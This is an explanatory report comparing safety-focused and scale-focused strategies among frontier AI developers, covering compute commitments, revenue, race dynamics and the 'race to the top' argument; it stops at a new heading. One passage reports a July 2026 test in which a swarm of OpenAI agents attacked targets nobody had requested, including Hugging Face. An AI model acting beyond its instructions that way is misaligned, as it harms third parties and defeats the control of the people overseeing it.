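# Competing on safety or on scale: frontier AI developers' strategies and their effect on the capabilities race

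## What developers compete on, and what it means to slow the race

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. They all sell roughly the same thing, a general-purpose model that writes, programs and carries out tasks, but they compete in different ways. Some rely mainly on compute, the processing power used to train and run the models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, has also tried to be safer, more reliable and better suited to business customers than its rivals.

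People disagree about how a developer that prioritizes safety affects the rest of the industry. Anthropic's leaders say that a successful and careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too. Some critics answer that such a company adds one more fast competitor, and others that commercial pressure will override good intentions at any company. Much of the disagreement arises because "safety" and "slow" each have several meanings.

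### What the developers compete for

Developers compete most visibly for customers, and they earn from them in different ways. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of his company's revenue came through its API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products. OpenAI relied more on its own applications, chiefly ChatGPT. Buyers can compare the models directly on price. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text), down from $10 for its predecessor, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input price eight days later.

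Revenue does not yet cover everything these companies want to build, so they also compete for investors. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A leading model helps attract investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated the new models' benchmark scores as good news for the listing.

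Capital matters so much because of scaling. Since around 2020, developers have found that a language model improves fairly predictably as they train it with more compute, data and parameters. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, not a fixed extra amount, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and training GPT-5 in 2025 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, some 200 times more. More compute does not always produce a more capable model. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on Epoch's capability index (Epoch marks both compute estimates as speculative). Developers also still need capital as costs fall. In ChinaTalk's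 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given quality fell about fourfold a year, and said that developers spent all of the savings and more on training better models.

Developers also compete for two things whose value is harder to estimate: researchers, who are few and can choose their employer, and influence over the rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, but thought it was mistaken about the company's motives. In late 2026, according to *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, Sacks said that Anthropic was lobbying for a safety law to cover every model trained with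 more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models take, so that start-ups would carry the same burden as the largest companies. This is an opponent's description of private lobbying, but it shows why the threshold in a safety law is also a commercial question.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Product reliability is safety that the customer notices, meaning few errors, data protection and predictable behaviour. A bank whose assistant invents account balances will look for another supplier. Catastrophic-risk safeguards protect against large harms that would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developer. These include training a model to refuse help with a biological weapon, guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft, and checking whether it might act outside human control.

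Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms at the same price. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available only to verified organisations. TecAdmin relays Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 wrongly blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. Honest customers notice a biology safeguard mainly when it blocks them by mistake, so fewer false alarms are a real improvement for them. But they would notice much the same improvement if the developer had loosened the safeguard, and they can't easily tell whether it became more accurate or less strict.

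Some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. A programming agent that stays within its instructions is worth money to its user and is also less likely to attack third parties. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that more capable agents with the same defect could have been catastrophic. A business that wants to deploy agents has its own reasons to worry about such behaviour, but it has much less reason to pay to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights.

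Markets undersupply such protection for the same reason that they undersupply clean air. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer *c* and reduces expected harm by *H*, and a share *s* of that harm would fall on the developer and its paying customers. Society gains whenever *H* is greater than *c*, but the developer gains only when *sH* is greater than *c*. As a hypothetical example, if the safeguard costs $50 million, prevents $1 billion of expected harm and *s* is 2%, the private benefit is $20 million. A company that considers only its own finances will then skip a measure whose benefit to society is twenty times its cost. Liability law raises *s* because victims can sue, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Amodei wants to keep existing liability but says it is not enough alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on this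 point but disagrees with much else.

Competition increases *c*, the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to be safer, because the developer also loses ground to rivals. The critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's listing documents, in which the company told prospective shareholders that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

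Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled this formally, in work summarised by UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Their firms race to build artificial general intelligence, systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, and resources that go into speed cannot go into safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the probability of disaster rises. Staying out doesn't protect a firm, because a catastrophe would hit it anyway, so in some circumstances firms keep racing even after the expected value of the whole project has turned negative. This result describes an idealised race rather than the observed behaviour of real companies, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the winner's prize is very large.

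### What makes it a race

Developers can compete without racing, for example by each improving its models at whatever pace its own customers and engineers support. In a capabilities race, each developer speeds up because it expects rivals to gain from being first, so evidence of a race would be a developer changing its pace in response to a rival's move.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the standard example. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022. Google had been careful with such systems, and SiliconANGLE (2022) described its executives as still publicly cautious about new AI features that December. Inside the company, management had declared a "code red", according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by other outlets. Chief executive Sundar Pichai "upended" the work of numerous groups, and teams moved to AI prototypes and products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at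 ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. By January, Google had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to an account carried by Deccan Herald. It announced a test launch of its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder later relayed a Bloomberg report that every major Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

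Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google already had. LaMDA had caused controversy the year before, when an engineer described it as sentient (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT therefore changed what Google released, and when, more clearly than it changed what Google could build. The reassigned teams suggest that development also sped up, though nobody can observe how fast Google would have moved if OpenAI had waited.

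### How close the developers are

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an unusual leap or that competition has since become much fiercer, and both explanations are plausible.

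The seven-week figure overstates how often one company overtakes another, because Epoch counts every new top model, and the new leader often comes from the developer already in first place. In Epoch's data, OpenAI held first place from April to November 2025 with four successive models, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Epoch also counts any increase, however small. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it can miss a lead that a developer has with an internal model.

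Still, the leading models were closely matched in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points after its release, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Astra was tied for first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days.

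On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of development, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that he called this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He had an interest in making the delay sound significant, but Epoch AI's figures support his claim about how close the companies are. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is nearly the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. The delay may have set Anthropic back by less than that, since the company continued smaller-scale research in the meantime.

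The gap with China is larger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, have run about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Chinese developers stay close partly by training on the leaders' model outputs and copying methods the leaders have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this the gap would be 13 or 14 months.

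Developers have a motive to race even when leads last only seven weeks, because they have reason to think a future lead could be worth more. If AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, a small advantage could grow instead of eroding. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

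### Three meanings of slowing down

In the plainest sense, slowing the race means that a given capability arrives later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025; if no model had reached 150 until 2026, the race would have been slower in this sense. In his September essay, Amodei asked for slower growth in capabilities and specified that he did not mean a halt to training or technical progress.

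"Slowing the race" can also mean adding more safeguards at a given level of capability. The model has the same abilities, but its developer has tested it for longer and made it harder to steal or misuse. Developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards at each level of capability. These safeguards need not delay the development of the capability itself. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on compute or on automated research, which slow the growth of capability, from rules that make developers hold finished models back for testing while work continues on the next ones.

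Finally, slowing the race can mean reducing the pressure on each developer to hurry, so that an extra month of testing no longer seems to give a rival an advantage. Nobody can measure this pressure directly. In the Chicago model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving cautiously gives its competitors reason to slow down too, and common rules can have a similar effect. This is one reason a company might ask for regulation out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also sees the pressure as the problem, with a few companies racing for market share and investors' money. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he doubts that its chief executive should set the pace.

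The same strategy can help in one of these senses and hurt in another, as Amodei (2026) concedes about his own company, Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls its theory a "race to the top", in which a developer that succeeds while being safer pushes its rivals to become safer too. He writes that the push is stronger from first place, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If he is right on both counts, Anthropic's success leads to more safeguards on everyone's models but also makes those models arrive sooner. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the safeguards achieve. Mowshowitz, who thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, considers it a poor one.

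Anthropic's six-week delay also has several separate effects. It gives the company time to protect its next model better. It postpones the arrival of a new level of capability only if Anthropic would have reached that level first or if other developers also slow down. It could ease or increase the pressure to race, because a rival that learns of the delay could relax or try to overtake Anthropic.

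## How safety-focused and scale-focused strategies differ

OpenAI is the clearest example of a scale-focused strategy, competing mainly through more compute, larger training runs and wider distribution than its rivals. Anthropic follows a safety-focused strategy, competing on safety and reliability as well. In January 2026 the two companies still described themselves as near opposites, with OpenAI spending enormous sums and Anthropic managing with less. By November, Anthropic had committed to almost $900 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute, and OpenAI was pursuing Anthropic's business customers.

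### The case for scale

In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which taekim described in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI sees an advantage in a cycle where more compute trains a more capable model, the model attracts users and investors, and their money pays for the compute to train the next one. Quartz (2026) adds that OpenAI expected better chips and better models to make each answer cheaper, and the savings to pay for improvements that bring in more customers. If this is right, a developer that gets ahead on compute should stay ahead.

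OpenAI measures its compute in gigawatts, the electrical power that its data centres draw. By its own figures, it had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its revenue in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, according to a post by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported by Tom's Hardware. Each year, that was about $10 billion per gigawatt. Friar took the pattern to mean that adding compute adds revenue. But a company whose sales are growing also buys more compute to serve its customers, and three data points are too few to tell which caused the other.

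By November 2025 OpenAI had signed computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion over eight years, which Fortune (2025) called a bet on dominance. Almost $100 billion of its spending was for backup capacity that future products and research might need. The investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could afford such commitments. Altman replied that revenue was well above that, Ma (2025) reports. Even at $20 billion, revenue would have to grow almost ninefold to match the average yearly commitment of $175 billion. Five months later, Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. The two figures cover different periods, so the lower one does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had cut its plans.

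Meta and xAI also compete through scale, but they finance it differently. Meta can pay for data centres largely from its advertising profits, and it can offer a model to billions of people through its social networks. Musk's xAI built its position on very large data centres, beginning with Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). xAI's record also weakens the case for scale. Grok 4 probably had a far larger training run than GPT-5 but was no better. xAI now rents scarce computing capacity to Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic can earn more from it than xAI can.

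OpenAI also defends wide and early release as a way to learn. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes that the company launched ChatGPT as a research preview to find out what would happen when ordinary people could use a frontier model directly. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists both revenue and "real-world feedback" among the benefits of wide adoption. The safety argument is that testers cannot imagine everything that millions of users will try, so a developer should release models while they are still weak enough that mistakes do little harm, and fix problems before releasing stronger ones. OpenAI has called this iterative deployment.

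The argument works well for failures that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, such as a chatbot inventing legal cases, but badly for rare and severe ones. The first successful use of a model to build a biological weapon, for example, would already be a disaster. The argument also doesn't address dangerous behaviour that appears before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Early release also puts pressure on competitors, as Google's reaction to ChatGPT showed.

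### The case for doing more with less

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, made the opposing case to CNBC on 3 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals*, she said that Anthropic had always had "a fraction" of its competitors' compute and capital, yet its models had been the most capable for most of the past several years. CNBC called the approach "do more with less". It relied on better training data, extra training after the main run to improve reasoning, and products that are cheap to run and easy to adopt.

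She accepted that models still improve with compute but said that compute was not the only route to success, Chang and Hsiao report in *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race*. She distinguished a technology curve, which shows how fast models improve, from an economic curve, which shows how fast organisations put them to use. A hospital or an insurer may need a year to adopt a model that took a few months to improve. A developer that buys compute to match the technology curve could be left with fixed costs that its sales cannot cover.

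Dario Amodei said in February that a developer has to order compute long before it knows what its sales will be, and that if it overestimates its growth, it still owes the money and may go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reports that he preferred to risk turning some customers away, and that he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly. But he also described Anthropic's purchases as comparable to those of the biggest players.

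Selling to businesses was supposed to make Anthropic's smaller bet safer. Daniela Amodei argued that companies pay for tools with predictable value and use them often. They also have to get a supplier through procurement, connect it to their systems and train their staff, so changing supplier is expensive, whereas consumers can switch chatbots in a minute. Safety is part of the same sales argument. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's claim that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win large customers. These claims are mainly about product reliability and don't establish whether customers would also pay for safeguards against catastrophic risk.

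Daniela Amodei's description of Anthropic as the efficient underdog needs some qualification. OpenAI estimated in its memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate that number, since it wanted investors to see Anthropic as small. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, or roughly $6.4 billion per gigawatt, while OpenAI earned more than $10 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI also had the most capable model, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, for more than half of the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2025. Claude may still have been ahead on particular tasks, such as programming, that matter more to business customers than a general index does.

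For those customers, efficiency means the price of a finished piece of work. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, calculates this as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds with probability *q* needs 1/*q* attempts on average. If one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, a completed task costs about $1.11. A rival at 25 cents per attempt is cheaper if it succeeds more than 22.5% of the time. By PitchBook's formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries still costs a quarter less than one that succeeds at the first try, although PitchBook claims it is no cheaper. PitchBook's better argument for the expensive model is that failures cluster, because a model that has misread a task will probably misread it again.

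### What the two companies planned to spend

The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $235 billion on training and running its models from 2025 to 2028. In its optimistic forecast, Anthropic expected to spend less than a third of that, although both companies expected similar revenue growth.

The only yearly figures come from a weaker source, the website Aigazine, but they are compatible with The Information's totals. Aigazine puts compute spending in 2025 at about $6 billion for Anthropic and $15 billion for OpenAI, and in 2028 at $27 billion and $111 billion. If these figures are accurate, OpenAI planned to spend 2.5 times as much as Anthropic in 2025 and about four times as much in 2028.

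The 2025 figure for Anthropic turned out to be roughly right. Using The Information's reporting, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers that year, or $6.8 billion in all.

Both forecasts for 2028 soon looked too low. OODAloop, summarising a later report on the two companies' finances, says OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion in 2028 on compute for research alone, more than the earlier figure for all its compute. It expected to burn $85 billion that year, even after almost doubling its sales. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that Anthropic raised its 2026 sales forecast to as much as $18 billion, but its expenses were growing even faster, and it now expected positive cash flow in 2028, a year later than before.

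That forecast then became outdated as well. Anthropic's revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in that period, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year, well above the $27 billion it had reportedly planned for 2028.

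### Anthropic's turn to scale

Anthropic had about $100 billion of compute commitments when Daniela Amodei was interviewed in January. The documents for its share listing later in the year describe much larger spending plans, though the totals quoted from them measure different things. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

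Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October left the total for its computing commitments blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated roughly $800 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion, some of it conditional. On 2 November Anthropic published its own figure of about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, this figure excludes $125 billion to $150 billion in planned spending on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD, because those deals have no fixed dollar amounts.

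Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that it must pay the difference if it uses less. Its agreements with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) run into 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. But according to the September draft, Anthropic could cancel most of its xAI contracts, then worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

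In January, Anthropic's commitments were about a fourteenth of OpenAI's headline $1.4 trillion. By November, they were nearly two thirds of that figure and exceeded the $600 billion that OpenAI reportedly planned to spend by 2030. These ratios are rough because the contracts run for different lengths, but no plausible adjustment would make the gap as wide as it was in January.

Anthropic's reasoning about compute had also moved closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI told its investors in April that "compute is now a product constraint" and that Anthropic's caution looked "more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Anthropic predicted in its draft prospectus that the supply of advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Its caution had already cost it money. Anthropic normally books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter demand exceeded what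 it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

A change in margins could explain much of this turn. In a standard inventory model, a company orders capacity before it knows how much customers will want. Each unit costs *c* and brings in revenue of *p* if a customer uses it. The company loses *c* on each unused unit and forgoes a profit of *p* − *c* on each unit of demand it can't meet. It maximises its expected profit by ordering enough capacity to cover demand with probability (*p* − *c*)/*p*, which is its margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

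Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that this share rose from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% in the first half of 2026. At a 12% margin, the best order would cover demand in only 12% of possible futures, while at an 85% margin it would cover demand in 85% of them. The model ignores bankruptcy, which favors smaller orders, and the use of idle chips for research, which favors larger ones. Still, it shows how a company could move from small orders to very large ones without becoming more reckless.

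Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, rather than on serving customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, which would keep research's share high. Anthropic differs little from a scale-focused developer in this respect, because both sell their current models largely to pay for the next ones.

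"Do more with less" still holds for money. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. In late 2025, by contrast, OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The expense figures above imply that it fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when the company was buying capacity in a hurry. The ratio is also weaker evidence of clever engineering than it seems, because it rises whenever customers will pay more for the same computation.

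The contracts matter for safety because Anthropic owes Amazon the minimum even if it delays a model. While demand exceeds supply, it can reduce the loss by using the idle chips to serve existing customers. But if demand weakened, it would have a strong reason to release something new.

Anthropic's suppliers are also encouraging it to scale up. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing, paid in instalments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. All of them sell chips, data-centre capacity or chip manufacturing.

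### Customers, products and releases

The two companies still differ most in who pays them. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Around 250 of them had paid at least $10 million. In the first half of the year, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose buyers are mostly businesses. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude took up at most about 7% of Anthropic's compute spending. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of consumers, most of whom use ChatGPT without paying. It presents this as a public benefit of having more compute, since it can offer its tools to people who could not afford an expensive subscription.

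OpenAI is narrowing this difference. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of American businesses' spending on AI had risen to 40% by April 2026, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. OpenAI's executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and focused the company on programming tools and business customers. Its programming agent, Codex, had three million weekly users, up from two million less than a month before.

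These shifts also cast doubt on the claim that switching costs protect a supplier. If business customers rarely changed supplier, OpenAI could not easily have lost so much of the market. Its share may have fallen partly because the market grew and the new spending went to Anthropic, without anyone cancelling a contract. Anthropic reports that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, which shows how fast they expanded their use but not how hard it would be for them to leave. More than half of its larger customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, and this may make leaving harder. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

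Anthropic's release policy is harder to interpret. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for cybersecurity work, because of what the model could do. OpenAI suggested a different motive to its investors by pointing them to an analysis by Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and had raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the compute for a general release.

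Thompson's explanation is plausible for April, when Anthropic was short of compute, but it does not fit the company's later practice of restricting Mythos 5.2 and not Fable 5.2. The two share one underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run.

OpenAI normally treats broad use as a source of safety information, though it will still limit a model it considers dangerous. Anthropic puts more of the burden of proof on the developer before release. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its CEO, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

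Anthropic's ownership structure makes such a promise easier to keep. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must by law balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects the majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the company to drop or keep a safeguard. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would make the company keep one. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

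### Google DeepMind and smaller developers

Neither strategy describes every developer well. Google DeepMind has more resources than a start-up could raise, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has far fewer.

| Developer | Compute and money | Main customers | Approach to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Long contracts with cloud and chip companies, paid for by investors and sales | Consumers, and increasingly businesses | Wide use, partly to learn from it |
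| Anthropic | Similar contracts, paid for by investors and sales | Mainly businesses | Wide use of safeguarded models, restricted access to others |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own chips, data centres and profits | Users of Google's services, and cloud customers | Adds models to existing services |
| Z.ai | A much smaller budget | Businesses and programmers | Publishes model weights |

Google DeepMind has a scale-focused strategy, but it is under less financial pressure than OpenAI. Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres and can pay for both out of its search and advertising business, so its AI models do not have to earn back their cost quickly. Google also profits when its competitor Anthropic succeeds. Anthropic calls itself more careful than Google but depends on it for much of its compute, and has committed about $121 billion to it. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth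 more than $100 billion at the offering price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their interests may differ from its own.

All of these companies draw on the same supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together still use less than half of the world's AI compute. This has let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world total has grown, by taking capacity that would otherwise have gone to others. Once the leading developers hold most of the world's compute, each can outpace the growth in total supply only by taking capacity from the others.

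Z.ai fits the phrase "do more with less" better than Anthropic now does. Like other Chinese developers, it stays within months of the leaders while spending a small fraction of what they do. But it publishes its models' weights, so users can remove the safeguards and the company cannot recall the models. A developer can be frugal without being especially cautious, and Anthropic's large orders do not by themselves make it careless.

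## The case that a safety-focused competitor raises its rivals' standards

Anthropic's safety argument for spending so heavily on compute rests on its founders' belief that they can start a race to the top only if they build some of the most capable models themselves. In such a race, a company shows that responsible practices are workable, so that competition for customers, staff and reputation leads other companies to adopt them. Mowshowitz points out that this is different from hurrying to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI.

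### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that many actors can build it and that the size of the risk depends on how they do so, including which safeguards they test, how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a careful company that stays out of the industry prevents little harm and gives up its influence over everyone else. Amodei had argued in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

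Amodei also believes that example persuades better than argument. He worked at OpenAI for about five years before he left to found Anthropic. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision of how to run a company, and better to leave with people you trust, build a company that customers and researchers like, and let others copy it. He added that it didn't matter who won as long as good practices spread. By that standard, Anthropic would fail if good practices didn't spread, even if it became the largest AI company in the world.

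In the first section's cost model, a developer that considered only its finances adopted a safeguard if the private benefit, *sH*, was greater than the cost, *c*. For a rival, the race to the top adds *r*, the value of the customers, recruits and goodwill that it gains by having the safeguard or would lose by lacking it. The rival then adopts the safeguard if *sH* + *r* is greater than *c*. In the earlier example, the safeguard cost $50 million and brought the developer $20 million, so *r* would have to exceed $30 million. Even without *r*, the developer would adopt the safeguard if someone found a way to provide it for less than $20 million.

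The source of *r* changes as a practice spreads. The first company to adopt it gains by standing out. Amodei accepts that Anthropic loses this advantage when others catch up and then has to think of something new. Once most companies have adopted the practice, *r* is mainly the penalty for looking irresponsible without it. If the penalty is large enough, no company gains by dropping the practice, and the industry stays in what Amodei calls a "better equilibrium". If nobody would notice a company dropping the practice, each company can save money by doing so.

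For a safeguard to raise a rival's standards, someone the rival wants to please must be able to see it. The reward for adopting it must also outweigh the burden. And the safeguard must be useful, because competition can spread impressive but useless practices just as well as useful ones.

### Why the careful developer has to be near the frontier

A safety-focused developer with no customers puts no pressure on its rivals, because they lose no contracts to it and can dismiss its caution as easy for a company with nothing to sell. Dubach (2026) adds in *Two Anthropics* that having a frontier model helps Anthropic hire the best safety researchers and gives it credibility with policymakers.

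Anthropic also wants large models for its research, as it explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods need a capable model to work. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself according to written principles. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them will be able to prove it.

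Anthropic does not need to be first to raise its rivals' standards. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap to the best public models had narrowed. Mowshowitz notes Amodei's admission that a company can run a race to the top from second or joint first place. The argument therefore supports staying close to the frontier but does not by itself justify advancing it.

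Amodei thinks that Anthropic's influence is strongest when it leads, but this also depends on rivals believing that safety helped it win. When OpenAI turned to programming tools and business customers, it was copying what Anthropic sold, not necessarily its safeguards. Dubach argues that rivals have less reason to imitate Anthropic's safety practices as it becomes a serious competitor for their contracts. That is right if rivals believe that Anthropic won for other reasons and that more safeguards would only slow their attempt to catch up.

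### Customers

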